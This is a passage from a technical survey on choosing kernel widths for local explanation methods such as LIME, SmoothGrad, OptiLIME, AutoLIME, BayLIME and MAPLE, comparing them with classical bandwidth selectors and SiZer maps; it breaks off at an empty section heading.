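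Cross-validated widths can also vary widely between samples. In simulations with 200 points, *On Asymptotic Normality of the Local Polynomial Regression Estimator with Stochastic Bandwidths* (2014) reports a standard deviation of 0.04 for the chosen width with one test function and 11.6 with another, whose values varied less relative to the noise. Replacing the theoretically best width with a data-driven one affected the estimated slopes more than the estimated function values.

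### Plug-in rules

A plug-in rule takes the formula for the best width and replaces its unknowns, the noise variance s² and the curvature θ, with estimates. *An Effective Bandwidth Selector for Local Least Squares Regression* (Ruppert, Sheather and Wand, 1995) develops three such rules for local linear fits with one feature.

The rule of thumb, the simplest of the three, splits the data into at most five blocks, fits a fourth-degree polynomial to each, and estimates the curvature and the noise from those fits. The direct plug-in rule uses the same polynomials only to set preliminary widths. It then estimates the curvature with a local cubic fit and the noise with a local linear one, and puts these better estimates into the formula. The third rule makes the preliminary width depend on the final one and solves the resulting equation.

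All three rules are designed to minimize the average squared error in the curve's height over the whole range of the data, and they assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. Ruppert and colleagues compared them on three curves with sample sizes of 100 and 500. The direct rule ranked first or tied for first in five of the six settings. The equation-solving rule produced a width that was far too large in two of 3,000 samples.

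They also show that the relative error in the widths chosen by the two better rules shrinks as n^(−2/7), whereas earlier work had found n^(−1/10) for cross-validation. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times as much data with a plug-in rule and about 1,000 times as much with cross-validation.

This advantage depends on the preliminary fits. The textbook chapter applies two rules to 250 points from a rapidly oscillating curve. The direct plug-in rule gives a width of 0.052. A rule of thumb based on a single fourth-degree polynomial gives 0.349, nearly seven times as wide, because the polynomial can't follow the oscillations. Lin and colleagues object to plug-in rules because they depend on preliminary fits and because their formulas become unwieldy with several features. C. R. Loader describes how strongly advocates of plug-in rules criticized the older methods.

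### Lepski's method

Cross-validation and the plug-in rules above return one width for the whole data set, although both have local versions. Lepski's method can choose a separate width at each point x, so it seems closer to explaining a single prediction. *Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters with Trial Heterogeneity* (2025) describes the method as starting with a wide window and narrowing it until further narrowing no longer reduces the bias significantly relative to the variance. This selects the widest window whose estimate agrees, within random error, with the estimates from all the narrower ones.

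To apply it one must know how large the random error is. *Nonparametric regression with martingale increment errors* (2010) computes it from

L(h) = Σ 1/sᵢ²,

where the sum runs over the observations within h of x and sᵢ is the noise in observation i. The standard error of their weighted average is 1/√L(h). Two estimates that differ by much more than this probably differ because of bias.

The method searches for the width at which bias and random error are about equal, rather than minimizing an explicit error formula, and the user doesn't need to know how smooth the curve is. With several features, each may have its own width, so one set of widths can be narrower than another for some features and wider for others. *Universal pointwise selection rule in multivariate function estimation* (2008) handles such cases by comparing estimates through auxiliary ones and then minimizing a criterion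 directly.

### Querying a model without noise

An ordinary trained network always returns the same score for the same picture, so s is zero. The leading random term in Masry and Mielniczuk's expansion of the fitted slopes is built entirely from the differences Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ), which are then also zero. The remaining randomness is in the positions of the data points, which an explainer can choose but a statistician usually has to accept.

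Suppose, as in C-LIME, that we draw n copies x + hu, where u is a standard Gaussian number, and fit a line by ordinary least squares. For one feature, a smooth f and a small h,

f(x + hu) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)hu + f″(x)h²u²/2 + f‴(x)h³u³/6.

The cubic term tilts the line by f‴(x)h²/2, so the squared bias is of order h⁴, as before. The quadratic term makes the line miss the copies by amounts of order h², and in a finite sample these errors do not cancel exactly. Averaged over n copies, they leave an error of order h²/√n in height, and dividing by the distance h gives an error of order h/√n in the slope. The variance is therefore of order h²/n. Working out the Gaussian averages gives 5f″(x)²h²/(2n).

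The number of features, p, changes the constants but not the orders, because all n copies land in the neighborhood whatever p is.

With noisy data, the variance of the slope grows without limit as the window narrows, but when the model has no noise, both the variance and the bias fall to zero. The table illustrates this with the worked example f = −0.5x₁ + 0.3 sin(5x₁) + 0.4x₂, assuming 1,000 copies. It uses the point x₁ = 0.1, where the gradient for x₁ is 0.82, because the second derivative in x₁ is zero at the origin. The last column gives the variance that would be added if each prediction had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

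| Width h | Squared bias | Variance without noise | Added variance with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.00008 | 0.004 |
| 0.03 | 0.0002 | 0.00003 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | 0.10 |

Without noise, the total error keeps falling as the width shrinks, whereas with noise it is smallest near a width of 0.05. Minimizing expected squared error therefore leads to an intermediate width for the noisy model and the plain gradient for the noise-free one.

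Rounding error in computer arithmetic limits how small the width can usefully be. If each prediction has a rounding error of about 10⁻⁷, which is typical of single precision, and these errors behave like noise, the best width in the example is about 0.0001. Backpropagation doesn't have this problem because it never divides by a small distance.

Without noise, all three selectors push the width toward zero, but for different reasons. The plug-in formula has the noise variance s² as a factor in its numerator, so it gives a width of zero when s is zero. Software might return a larger width because it estimates the noise from the residuals of preliminary polynomial fits, and for a noise-free model those residuals measure only how badly the polynomials fit. If cross-validation uses fresh copies at each width h, its score improves as h shrinks because the model's outputs are easier to predict over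 a smaller neighborhood.

Without noise, the random error in Lepski's method is zero, so the method treats every difference between estimates as significant and returns the narrowest width available. If the scatter between samples of copies replaced the noise, the method would accept a width h as long as the bias, of order h², was no larger than the random error, of order h/√n for n queries. It would therefore accept widths up to order 1/√n. A user who made 100 times as many queries would get a neighborhood one tenth as wide for the same model and input.

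In their simulations, Lin and colleagues compare the fitted slopes with the true ones. This benchmark becomes practical for a neural network because backpropagation computes the true slopes. But the width that best reproduces the gradient is zero, and anyone who can run the comparison already has the gradient.

These derivations assume that f is smooth. For a ReLU network, the fit becomes almost exact once nearly every copy lies in the same linear region. For a random forest, the slopes at small widths are zero, with no bias or variance, so the criterion gives a perfect score to an uninformative explanation.

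### Reweighting a fixed sample

When LIME runs with binning switched off, only the kernel narrows the neighborhood, so about n·h^p of the copies carry appreciable weight. Replacing n with this number in h²/n gives a variance of order

h²/(n·h^p) = h^(2−p)/n.

The squared bias is still of order h⁴. With more than two features, the variance grows as h shrinks, and the total error is smallest when h is of order n^(−1/(p+2)). With one feature the variance shrinks with h, and with two it stays constant. In both cases, the total error keeps falling as h shrinks until the window contains too few copies to fit a line reliably.

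When p > 2, an intermediate kernel width is best, but this optimum comes from how the explainer sampled. With ten features and a kernel much narrower than τ, the standard deviation of the copies around x, halving τ puts more copies near x and reduces the best width by 44%, even though the model has not changed. Adding copies reduces the best width slowly, and halving it takes 4,096 times as many. If the explainer instead draws the copies at the chosen kernel width, there is no intermediate optimum.

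*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) centers LIME's copies on x and gives each feature its training-data standard deviation. For ten standardized features and 5,000 copies, with the kernel from LIME's code, the effective sample size is about 4,500 at the default width of 2.37. It falls to about 1,200 at a width of 1 and to 30 at a width of 0.5, where the fit still estimates 11 coefficients. Instability at narrow widths in this setting therefore isn't evidence that a wide scale describes the model better.

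Cross-validation on a fixed, noise-free sample can mislead in the same way. The error in height has a squared bias of order h⁴ and a variance of order h^(4−p)/n, so narrowing the window helps until it contains only a small, roughly fixed number of copies. The chosen width then reflects the typical spacing between copies, which is of order n^(−1/p).

### Where the classical theory does apply

Some models give different answers to the same input. A language model may sample its output, a network may run with random units switched off, and a service may add noise to its answers to protect privacy. If the explanation concerns the average answer, s is no longer zero. When we draw n copies at width h, the noise adds a variance of order s²/(n·h²), and the best width is of order (s²/n)^(1/6) regardless of the number of features. In the example above, the best width is about 0.05, and halving the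 best width would take 64 times as many queries.

| Setting | Variance of a slope | Best width |
|---|---|---|
| noisy data at given positions | 1/(n·h^(p+2)) | n^(−1/(p+6)) |
| noisy answers, copies drawn at width h | 1/(n·h²) | n^(−1/6) |
| no noise, copies drawn at width h | h²/n | zero, up to rounding |
| no noise, fixed sample reweighted | h^(2−p)/n | n^(−1/(p+2)) if p > 2 |

The squared bias is of order h⁴ in every row. When the answers are noisy, the best width still goes to zero as the number of queries grows, because the goal is still to estimate the gradient at x.

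Limits on the number of queries are a less clear case. Stadler and colleagues use experimental design, the statistical planning of which measurements to take, to reduce the thousands of evaluations that LIME makes for a single explanation. Their linear model has a remainder term for whatever the linear fit leaves out. When f is deterministic, that remainder comes from the shape of f, not from random noise, so repeating a query does not reduce it.

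If the goal is the gradient of a smooth, noise-free model, a small budget doesn't justify a wide neighborhood, since p + 1 queries very close to x are enough to compute all p slopes. A budget does create a real trade-off when one wants the average slope over a neighborhood of a stated width h₀. Drawing the copies slightly closer than h₀ introduces some bias but reduces the variance. For one feature and small widths, minimizing the sum of the two gives

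h² = h₀² − 5f″(x)²/(f‴(x)²n),

provided that the right-hand side is positive. At the point in the table, with h₀ = 0.1, the best sampling width is about 0.084 for 20 queries and 0.0997 for 1,000. With 20 queries the adjustment reduces the expected squared error by about 15%. Here the bias–variance calculation does what it should, because h₀ is fixed in advance and the best sampling width approaches it as n grows.

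The classical theory applies in full when the question is about the world and not about the model. For example, a bank may want to know how the risk of default changes with income among its real applicants. Whether a particular applicant defaults is partly chance, and the bank can't choose applicants' incomes or look up the true slope. Cross-validation, plug-in rules and Lepski's method are designed for problems like this. They would estimate the relationship among the applicants, but the bank's model may have learned a different one.

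### Estimating a slope and choosing which slope to estimate

The November 2026 paper *Locally Linear Generalized Single Index Regression* (2026) splits the error of a local slope in a way that makes the difficulty visible. Let v̂ be the slope fitted to a sample within a neighborhood of size ε, let v* be the slope that unlimited data from that neighborhood would give, and let v₀ be the quantity sought, which in that paper is a multiple of a gradient at a point. Then

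v̂ − v₀ = (v̂ − v*) + (v* − v₀).

The paper calls the first difference the statistical error and the second the localization bias. In the terms used for explanations, v* is the target at that width, so only the statistical error shrinks with more copies.

The second difference is an error only if the goal is v₀. In the example, a width of 1 gives a slope of −0.50 for x₁, while the gradient is 0.82. A selector aimed at the gradient would count this as a squared bias of 1.7, worse than anything in the table. But −0.50 is the right answer for distances of about 1, and the bias–variance formula has no term for the distance a reader is asking about.

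Statisticians use different criteria to choose a bandwidth depending on what they want to estimate. *On lead-lag estimation of non-synchronously observed point processes* (2026) estimates the time delay at which one series of events best predicts another, which is the location of a curve's peak. The usual criterion measures fit along the entire curve, including regions irrelevant to the peak, so the paper uses a Lepski-type method instead. It could make this choice because it had specified the quantity of interest beforehand.

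That step still needs an argument for explanations. Someone whose loan was refused may want to know what would happen if they paid off $5,000 of debt. The $5,000 determines the relevant width, which shouldn't shrink just because the bank can run more queries. Selectors built for explanations often replace the error in the gradient with another criterion, such as a combination of fidelity and stability, while scale-space methods keep many widths instead of choosing one.

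Once someone has chosen a width for a reason of this kind, they can use ordinary statistics to decide how many copies to draw. At a width of 0.1 in the example, C-LIME's slope has a variance of about 0.32/n with n copies, so a standard error of 0.01 requires about 3,200 copies. SmoothGrad's variance at the same point is 0.14/n, so it needs about 1,400.

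## Rules proposed for choosing the width of an explanation

Calculating how many copies an explanation needs requires first choosing a width, such as 0.1. Several research groups have proposed ways to automate that choice or make it matter less.

| Proposal | What it optimizes or uses | What the user still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| OptiLIME | the largest width that reaches a set R² | the level of R² |
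| Highest R² | R² itself | how to draw copies, how many features to keep |
| AutoLIME | a robust loss on rescaled errors | the loss's threshold, the spread of the copies |
| Spectral similarity | the match between two spectra | whether each pixel, image or data set gets its own width |
| BayLIME | a weighted average of a fit and a prior | the prior, its weight and the width |
| MAPLE | shared leaves in a random forest | the forest's settings |
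| Green LIME | precision from very few queries | the width |

### OptiLIME

In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) found that widening LIME's kernel on a one-feature example made the coefficients agree better from run to run but made the line fit the model less well. To manage this trade-off, they ask the user for a required R², such as 0.9, and search for the widest kernel that reaches it, which they expect to be the most stable one that meets the requirement. They also drop LIME's ridge penalty, because it is a remedy for noisy data and the perturbed copies carry the model's exact outputs.

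OptiLIME searches for the width that maximizes a score based on R². The score equals R² up to the required level and twice that level minus R² above it, so it peaks where R² equals the level. The score is noisy because each LIME run draws new perturbed copies of the input, so OptiLIME uses Bayesian optimization. It tries some random widths, fits a statistical model to their scores, and uses that model to pick each further width.

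The method measures stability with two indices from *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020). Both compare every pair of repeated runs at one width. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. Two lists of 7 features drawn at random from 20 would already share 35% on average. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how often two runs' 95% confidence intervals for the same coefficient overlap.

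Part of the trade-off that OptiLIME exploits comes from the CSI itself. If the intervals have the right length, two of them fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, so the expected score is about 99.4 whether a coefficient scatters by 1% of its value or by 100%. Barrera-Vicent and colleagues measured almost exactly this score at LIME's default width. A low score means that the intervals are too short, and the published formula makes them too short at small widths because it counts every copy as a full observation, however little weight the copy has. With ten standardized features, 5,000 copies centered on x, and fit errors that behave like noise of constant size, the expected CSI is above 99 at the default width, about 90 at a width of 1 and about 23 at 0.5.

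Visani and colleagues first tested the search on a fifth-degree polynomial model, which they fitted to 20 points from the curve x·sin(x) + 10. With a required R² of 0.9, 20 random tries and 40 guided ones, the search settled near a width of 0.3 for one point. They then tested it on a boosted-tree model of the risk of death over twenty years, using medical records of 14,407 people with 79 features each. The search took about two minutes per person on a laptop. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old.

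Visani and colleagues read these two figures as a difference between the people. But OptiLIME gave the 65-year-old a wider kernel, so the comparison mixes the effect of age with the effect of width. To separate the two effects, one would have to explain both people at the same width.

R² measures how badly a line misses the model, which is a different thing from how far its slope has moved. A parabola shows the difference, because with Gaussian copies its fitted slope is the same at every width. At a distance d from its lowest point,

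R² = d²/(d² + σ²/2),

so a required R² of 0.9 gives a width of 0.47d. The chosen neighborhood shrinks as x approaches the bottom of the curve, although this does nothing for the slope, and at the bottom itself no width qualifies. Something like this may have happened when Stadler and colleagues applied OptiLIME to 11 evenly spaced points on the same toy curve. The widths ranged from 0.01 to 0.29, and the smallest was at x = 5, close to the minimum of x·sin(x) at about 4.9.

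R² does not always fall as the width grows. In the two-feature example, it equals 0.9 at widths of about 0.15 and 0.99, where the slopes of x₁ are 0.65 and −0.50. OptiLIME's score is equally high at both widths, so the sign a user sees would depend on which widths the search happened to try. A rule that chose the largest qualifying width would not work either, because R² keeps rising toward 1 at larger widths and there is no largest one.

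### The width with the highest R²

Gaudel and colleagues recommend the width at which R² is highest, without requiring R² to reach a set level. They argue that explanations at this width also find the features the model uses. For time series, they measured this by coverage, the share of the segments used by the model that overlap with segments in the explanation. On StarlightCurves, a set of astronomical time series, coverage and R² peaked at the same widths.

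This evidence is useful, but measuring coverage requires knowing which segments the model uses, so they could do it only for transparent models such as a sparse logistic regression. For the ResNet, whose best widths differed 200-fold between inputs, they had R² but no ground truth. The rule therefore has the least support for models like the ResNet, where choosing a width for each input matters most. The comparison of average scores for s-LIME and LIME did not test the rule on individual inputs either, because it used one width for each combination of data set, model and explainer.

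Coverage also doesn't depend on signs, so an explanation that identifies the right six segments but reverses every sign still gets the maximum score. In the two-feature example, the narrowest and widest lines both have an R² near 1 and include the right features, but their signs for x₁ are opposite.

When s-LIME draws its copies at the chosen width and keeps every feature, R² approaches 1 as the width shrinks for any smooth model with a nonzero gradient. A peak at some positive width, like those for the ResNet, must therefore have another cause, possibly the limit of six features or rounding error in the predicted probabilities. If either is the cause, the network need not be especially close to linear over the distance where R² peaks.

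The height of the peak is also hard to interpret. For Fast Shapelets, a decision tree that looks for characteristic segments, the best average R² on StarlightCurves was only 0.25, but s-LIME's coverage was 0.68. An OptiLIME user who required an R² of 0.9 would usually have found no width for that model.

### AutoLIME and the rescaled errors

At a control-theory conference in December 2025, Porcari, Breschi and Formentin, in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, objected that OptiLIME's fixed R² makes the trade-off between fidelity and stability too rigid. AutoLIME has an inner and an outer optimization. The inner one is LIME's usual weighted least-squares fit at a given width. The outer one compares the resulting lines and picks the width whose errors have the smallest total Huber loss,

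H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise.

This loss grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few outliers cannot dominate it. The user sets δ, which is 1 in the tests.

Before applying the loss, AutoLIME divides the errors by their own spread. If εᵢ is the list of errors on copy i, one for each output of the model, the rescaled errors are

rᵢ = Λ^(−1/2) εᵢ, where Λ = (1/N) Σ εᵢεᵢᵀ.

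The squares of the rescaled errors therefore add up to N times the number of outputs for any line. A line whose errors are all 100 times larger gets the same score. For |r| > δ the loss equals r²/2 − (|r| − δ)²/2. Since the r²/2 terms have a fixed total, minimizing the loss means maximizing the sum of (|r| − δ)² over the large errors. AutoLIME thus favors the width whose errors have the heaviest tails.

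With one output and δ = 1, the average loss is 0.50 when all errors are the same size and 0.42 when they are normally distributed. It is 0.27 when 90% of the errors are zero and the other 10% share one size, whether that size is 0.01 or 1,000.

This preference makes some sense, because a good local line may follow most of the copies closely and miss the rest badly. Such a line scores well because the outer sum gives all copies equal weight. But whether a line follows most of the copies depends on how widely the user spread them. Porcari and colleagues present the criterion as maximum likelihood, but they leave out the term (N/2) log det Λ, which penalizes large errors and would appear in a likelihood with an unknown error covariance.

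AutoLIME was tested on a small neural network that predicts the next angle and speed of an unbalanced disk turned by a motor. AutoLIME sets the neighborhood's width to 1/√κ times the spread of the perturbed copies of the input, so a larger κ means a narrower neighborhood. It chose κ = 0.256 (a width of 2.0 spreads) where the network was almost linear, and κ = 3.377 (0.54 spreads) where the network was strongly curved. But the copies were twice as spread out in the second case, so the widths in radians, 0.99 and 0.54, differ less than the values of κ suggest.

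The width can hardly affect the slope at either point. Gravity acts on the disk through the sine of its angle. The strongly curved case is at 90 degrees, where the sine curve is symmetric, so if the network has learned the physics, the slope for the angle is zero at every width. At 180 degrees, the other case, the three settings that Porcari and colleagues compared (κ = 0, 0.256 and 1) would give slopes of 88%, 92% and 96% of the gradient. AutoLIME did respond to curvature in the expected direction, but the evidence is plots of two explanations, without repeated runs or a fidelity score, and neither case could have revealed a change of sign.

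AutoLIME's rescaling also has the odd effect here of inflating the errors for the disk's next angle until they count as much as the errors for its speed. The next angle is an exactly linear function of the current angle and speed, so the errors for that output are only the network's own small inaccuracies.

### Matching the spectra of the noise and the classifier

For SmoothGrad-Squared, Mehrpanah and colleagues choose σ by comparing the power spectrum of the classifier with the band of frequencies that the noise and the gradient together let through. They look for the σ at which the two have the most similar shape, as measured by cosine similarity. Computing a classifier's spectrum directly is impractical, so they use their formula for the averaged squared gradient to stand in for the overlap. What they end up maximizing is

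σ^(5/2) · E[(∇f)²].

In practice, one computes the SmoothGrad-Squared map at many noise levels σ, adds up the attributions in each map, multiplies each total by σ^(5/2), and chooses the σ that gives the largest result.

Since the formula for the squared gradient is wrong, this product isn't a similarity between spectra. (Even if the formula were right, the power would have to be 3/2, because the derivation drops a factor of σ from the spectrum of the noise.) The product keeps growing with σ for a linear model and for a single sine wave of any frequency, so the rule doesn't select a width in these cases.

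Mehrpanah and colleagues found peaks for a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and on Food101, a collection of food photographs. The peaks are probably due partly to how they applied the noise. They blended each picture with noise instead of adding noise on top, so as the noise level rises, the picture fades and the gradients are computed at an input that resembles it less and less.

Mehrpanah and colleagues evaluated the maps with two scores. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and records how fast the class probability drops, so a low score is good. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, and a high score is good. On ImageNet, a σ optimized for each image had a worse deletion score (0.187) than Smilkov and colleagues' rule of 10% of the input range (0.157). On Food101 the optimized σ did better, and they conclude that it can adapt to the data.

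Their main argument for the rule is that if everyone uses the optimal σ, nobody gets a contradictory map by picking another one. That is true of any convention, including a fixed 15%. Agreeing on σ removes disagreement between users, but the explanation remains just as sensitive to width. The user also has to decide whether to optimize σ for a data set, an image or a single pixel. If each pixel has its own σ, the attributions within one heatmap describe the model's behavior over different distances, and it is unclear what ranking them would mean.

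Mehrpanah and colleagues' alternative, SpectralLens, averages the squared gradients over all widths from 0 to 1. Instead of choosing one width, users choose how much weight to give each width. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this weighting an explanation prior, and they used equal weights for simplicity. SpectralLens had a deletion score of 0.169 on ImageNet.

### BayLIME and the weight of the prior

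Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, leave the width alone and try to make it matter less. They combine LIME's fit with a prior, which is an estimate of the coefficients made before querying the model about this input. With one feature and equal kernel weights w, the result is

coefficient = [λ · prior + αwn · fit] / (λ + αwn).

Here n is the number of copies, α is the precision of the linear fit, and λ is the number of observations the prior is equivalent to. Because the prior does not depend on the kernel, giving it more weight should reduce the effect of the width.

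Unusually, Zhao and colleagues measured width sensitivity directly. They drew 5,000 pairs of widths from a range set by hand, explained the same input at both widths, and divided the distance between the two lists of coefficients by the difference in width. Their measure, R, is the median of these ratios. They used about 1,000 copies, enough to keep sampling error small. R was clearly lower for BayLIME with an informative prior than for LIME. When BayLIME had no prior knowledge and fitted λ and α from the copies, R was about the same as LIME's.

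However, an explainer could get a perfect R of zero just by returning the prior, without ever querying the model. R also doesn't show whether a coefficient changed sign, and a sign change over a long range of widths can give a small R because the range is in the denominator.

The formula can make the coefficient depend on kernel width even when the model's slope does not. Suppose the slope is −0.5 at every width, the prior is 0.5, n is 1,000 and λ/α is 200, one of the values in the paper's experiments. With a wide kernel and an average weight of 0.5, the coefficient is −0.21. With a narrow kernel and an average weight of 0.01, it is 0.45. The narrow kernel reduces the evidence from the model to the equivalent of 10 fully weighted copies, so an analyst who narrowed the kernel to get closer to the input would mostly get the prior back.

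In the test of R, the prior was the average of LIME's explanations for similar inputs. Those explanations were also computed with a kernel width, so using this prior fixes one width while the other varies.

Run-to-run stability improves for the same reason R does. Across 200 repeated explanations of house-price predictions, the feature rankings agreed with each other more when the prior was informative, especially when there were few copies. Fidelity can also improve if the prior contains real information about the model. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used classifiers with a planted backdoor, a small pattern that triggers a chosen wrong answer, and took their prior from a backdoor detector. They scored each explanation by dividing the area it shared with the true trigger by the total area the two covered.

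| Method | BadNet attack | TrojanAttack |
|---|---|---|
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| Detector alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |

The gains over LIME are small, but they come from a prior that was poor on its own. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", and neither R nor a measure of run-to-run stability would reveal this problem.

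A surrogate can also be insensitive because it is too simple. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (March 2026) compares the explanations of an input with those of its neighbors, using increasingly large groups of neighbors. Linear LIME looks robust in large groups, which the paper attributes to "model rigidity rather than faithful local approximation".

### Neighborhoods learned from a forest

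A single width makes the neighborhood equally large in every direction. MAPLE, the method in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018), uses the data to determine the neighborhood's shape. It trains a random forest to reproduce the model's predictions. A training case gets a large weight if it often lands in the same leaf as x, and in each tree the cases in that leaf share the weight equally. MAPLE then fits a weighted linear model, using the features that reduce the error most at the roots of the trees.

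The trees split a feature finely where the model is steep in it, so the neighborhood is narrow in that direction and wide along features that don't matter. If the model jumps near x, the trees tend to split at the jump and the neighborhood lies on one side of x, so the user can take a lopsided neighborhood as a sign that a jump is close. All the points are real cases, which avoids the impossible inputs that Gaussian noise creates. Once the forest is trained, repeated explanations of an input are identical.

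The forest's settings still determine how local the explanation is. Larger leaves contain more cases, which widens the neighborhood. Plumb and colleagues choose the number of features by accuracy on held-out data. This criterion is reasonable for prediction, but it isn't tied to any particular distance from x.

Their evaluation also requires a width, that of the Gaussian noise they added to each test input. They measured how well the explanation predicted the model's output at the noisy inputs. The model was a support vector regression on standardized data. The table gives the root mean squared error (lower is better) for noise of width 0.1 and shows which method did significantly better at width 0.25.

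| Data set | Features | LIME, 0.1 | MAPLE, 0.1 | Better at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 8 | 0.282 | 0.150 | MAPLE |
| Happiness | 8 | 0.280 | 0.187 | MAPLE |
| Housing | 12 | 0.366 | 0.206 | MAPLE |
| Red wine | 12 | 0.295 | 0.204 | MAPLE |
| Day | 15 | 0.242 | 0.170 | neither |
| Music | 70 | 0.326 | 0.304 | LIME |
| Communities | 103 | 0.338 | 0.323 | LIME |
| Crimes | 103 | 0.183 | 0.232 | LIME |

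At a noise width of 0.1, MAPLE had the lower error on every data set except Crimes, where the difference was not significant. At 0.25, LIME had the lower error on the three data sets with the most features. Plumb and colleagues consider 0.25 unreasonably large for a local explanation in many dimensions, but that is debatable. With 103 features, noise of that width moves a case by about 2.5, while two random cases from standardized data are typically about 14 apart. Either way, which explainer does better on these three data sets depends on the width chosen for the test.

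Porcari and colleagues offer another way to learn neighborhoods from data. Their method, PWA-LIME, groups the copies into a user-chosen number of clusters that can each be fitted with a line, then explains the center of each cluster. Five clusters gave accurate local lines for the disk, but with two, the lines fitted at the centers could differ from the average trend of their clusters.

### Costly queries and recent practice

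Searching for a width can take far more queries than computing one explanation. Running LIME forty times with the package's default of 5,000 copies takes 200,000 queries for a single input. Stadler and colleagues consider such a search inappropriate when each query is resource-intensive, and their Green LIME assumes a suitable width is already known.

For a given width, Green LIME chooses its query points by D-optimal design, which minimizes the determinant of the estimated error matrix of the coefficients. It then scatters extra points very close to the chosen ones. Stadler and colleagues compared it with LIME on OptiLIME's toy curve, using ten queries per explanation and 100 repeats. Green LIME had the lower kernel-weighted error at 10 of the 11 points and the higher error at the remaining point, which was at the edge of the data. For most points, the width came from the computationally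 intensive search that Green LIME is meant to avoid.

The design also changes what the explanation describes. In an example with two features, the chosen positions lie where the kernel weight is about one eighth, or roughly two widths from x. The slope then comes mainly from differences between points about four widths apart and reflects little of what the model does between them. LIME's copies are densest near x, so the two schemes can give different slopes for a curved model at the same nominal width, even with unlimited queries.

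Stadler and colleagues add that the gradient may misrepresent how features affect predictions in a typical neighborhood of x. They aim to describe the average behavior in that neighborhood, so the width is part of the question being asked. This is a good reason to take the width as given, but it leaves open who should choose it.

Newer methods mostly improve parts of LIME other than the width. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) chooses which copies to query and reports the uncertainty of the coefficients, but the user still defines the kernel beforehand. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces the straight line with a more flexible surrogate, HF-LIME, and tests it at six widths from 0.1 to LIME's default, which it describes as too large to be truly local. HF-LIME had the lowest error at every width. For a random forest on a diabetes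 data set at a width of 0.1, it cut the error from 0.072 to 0.009. Because HF-LIME fits better at all six widths, a poor choice of width matters less, but R² or a similar measure of fit can no longer indicate which width to prefer.

Others fix the width by hand. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (May 2026) ran LIME with 200 Gaussian copies and a kernel width of 0.1 "to preserve locality". Whether this works depends on how far the copies are from x, because a kernel this narrow can give distant copies almost no weight, as in the wine example.

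## Reporting explanations over a range of widths

An explanation computed at a single width, such as 0.1, does not show how a slightly different width would have changed it. *Regional Explanations* (2026) applied LIME to the German credit data, which has 1,000 cases and 20 features, and found that slightly changing the kernel width could change the coefficients a great deal.

One alternative is to show the explanation at many widths. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) introduces a version of SHAP restricted to a neighborhood and recommends varying its kernel width to see the model's behavior at small and large scales. Varying the width can also show that a finding does not depend on it. When Koriche and colleagues varied the size of the neighborhood, LIME's relevance error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of their anchored explanations at every setting.

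### SiZer

In 1999, Chaudhuri and Marron introduced SiZer, short for "significant zero crossings", a statistical tool for such sweeps. It helps an analyst decide whether a bump in a smoothed curve is real or noise.

1. Choose a grid of locations x and a grid of bandwidths h, from almost no smoothing to almost a straight line.
2. At each pair (x, h), fit a line with Gaussian weights of width h and record its slope.
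3. Put a confidence interval around the slope, equal to the estimate plus or minus q standard errors.
4. Color the point (x, h) by where the interval lies.

Park, Hannig and Kang (2009), in *Improved SiZer for Time Series*, color a point on the map black if the whole interval for the slope is above zero, white if it is below, and gray if it contains zero. A darker gray means there are too few data points nearby to tell. Each row of the map shows where the curve rises and falls at one bandwidth, and each column shows how the slope at one location depends on the bandwidth. *A multivariate index for estimating seasonal shifts from temperature curves* (2026) draws such a map for daily temperatures in 2016, with the bandwidth h in days. As h increases, the short fluctuations disappear and only the broad pattern remains.

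Each row tests many slopes, so q has to be larger than the usual 1.96. Park and colleagues give a formula from earlier work,

q = Φ⁻¹((1 + 0.95^(1/l))/2),

where Φ⁻¹ gives percentiles of the normal distribution and l is roughly the number of independent blocks of data at that bandwidth. With one block q is 1.96, and with ten it is 2.80. According to *Advanced Distribution Theory for Significance in Scale Space* (2025), the original SiZer did not have a fully valid test, and Hannig and Marron supplied one in 2006. Correlated noise can still cause false findings. When Park and colleagues applied an earlier version of SiZer for time series to 100 values of correlated noise with no trend, the maps showed significant rises and falls.

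### The curve as seen at each scale

In ordinary curve fitting, a wide bandwidth causes bias because it blurs the true curve. Chaudhuri and Marron (2000), in *Scale Space View of Curve Estimation*, remove this bias by changing the target. At each bandwidth h, they estimate the true curve blurred by that amount instead of the true curve itself. This target is the average that the fitted curve would have over many samples, so the estimate is unbiased by definition. They take the idea from computer vision, where a scale space is a family of increasingly blurred versions of a picture.

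The same change of target also works for explanations, because the slope at width σ is exactly the gradient of the blurred model f_σ. But the map shows a slope for every width, so the reader still has to know which width their question is about.

Chaudhuri and Marron also prove that, for two common estimators with a Gaussian kernel, the number of peaks and valleys never grows as h increases. They compare this to heat spreading along a wire, which evens out hot and cold spots without creating new ones. But with a different kernel, they found three data points for which more smoothing adds a peak, and the number can also grow with local linear fits.

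In the two-feature example, the slope of x₁ at location x₁ and width σ is

−0.5 + 1.5 exp(−12.5σ²) cos(5x₁).

When σ is very small, a map of this slope has a positive stripe 0.49 wide every 1.26 units. The stripes narrow to 0.40 at σ = 0.2 and vanish at σ = 0.296, leaving a negative slope everywhere. The origin is at the center of a stripe, so the slope there stays positive over a wider range of σ than at most other points.

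### Many features and no noise

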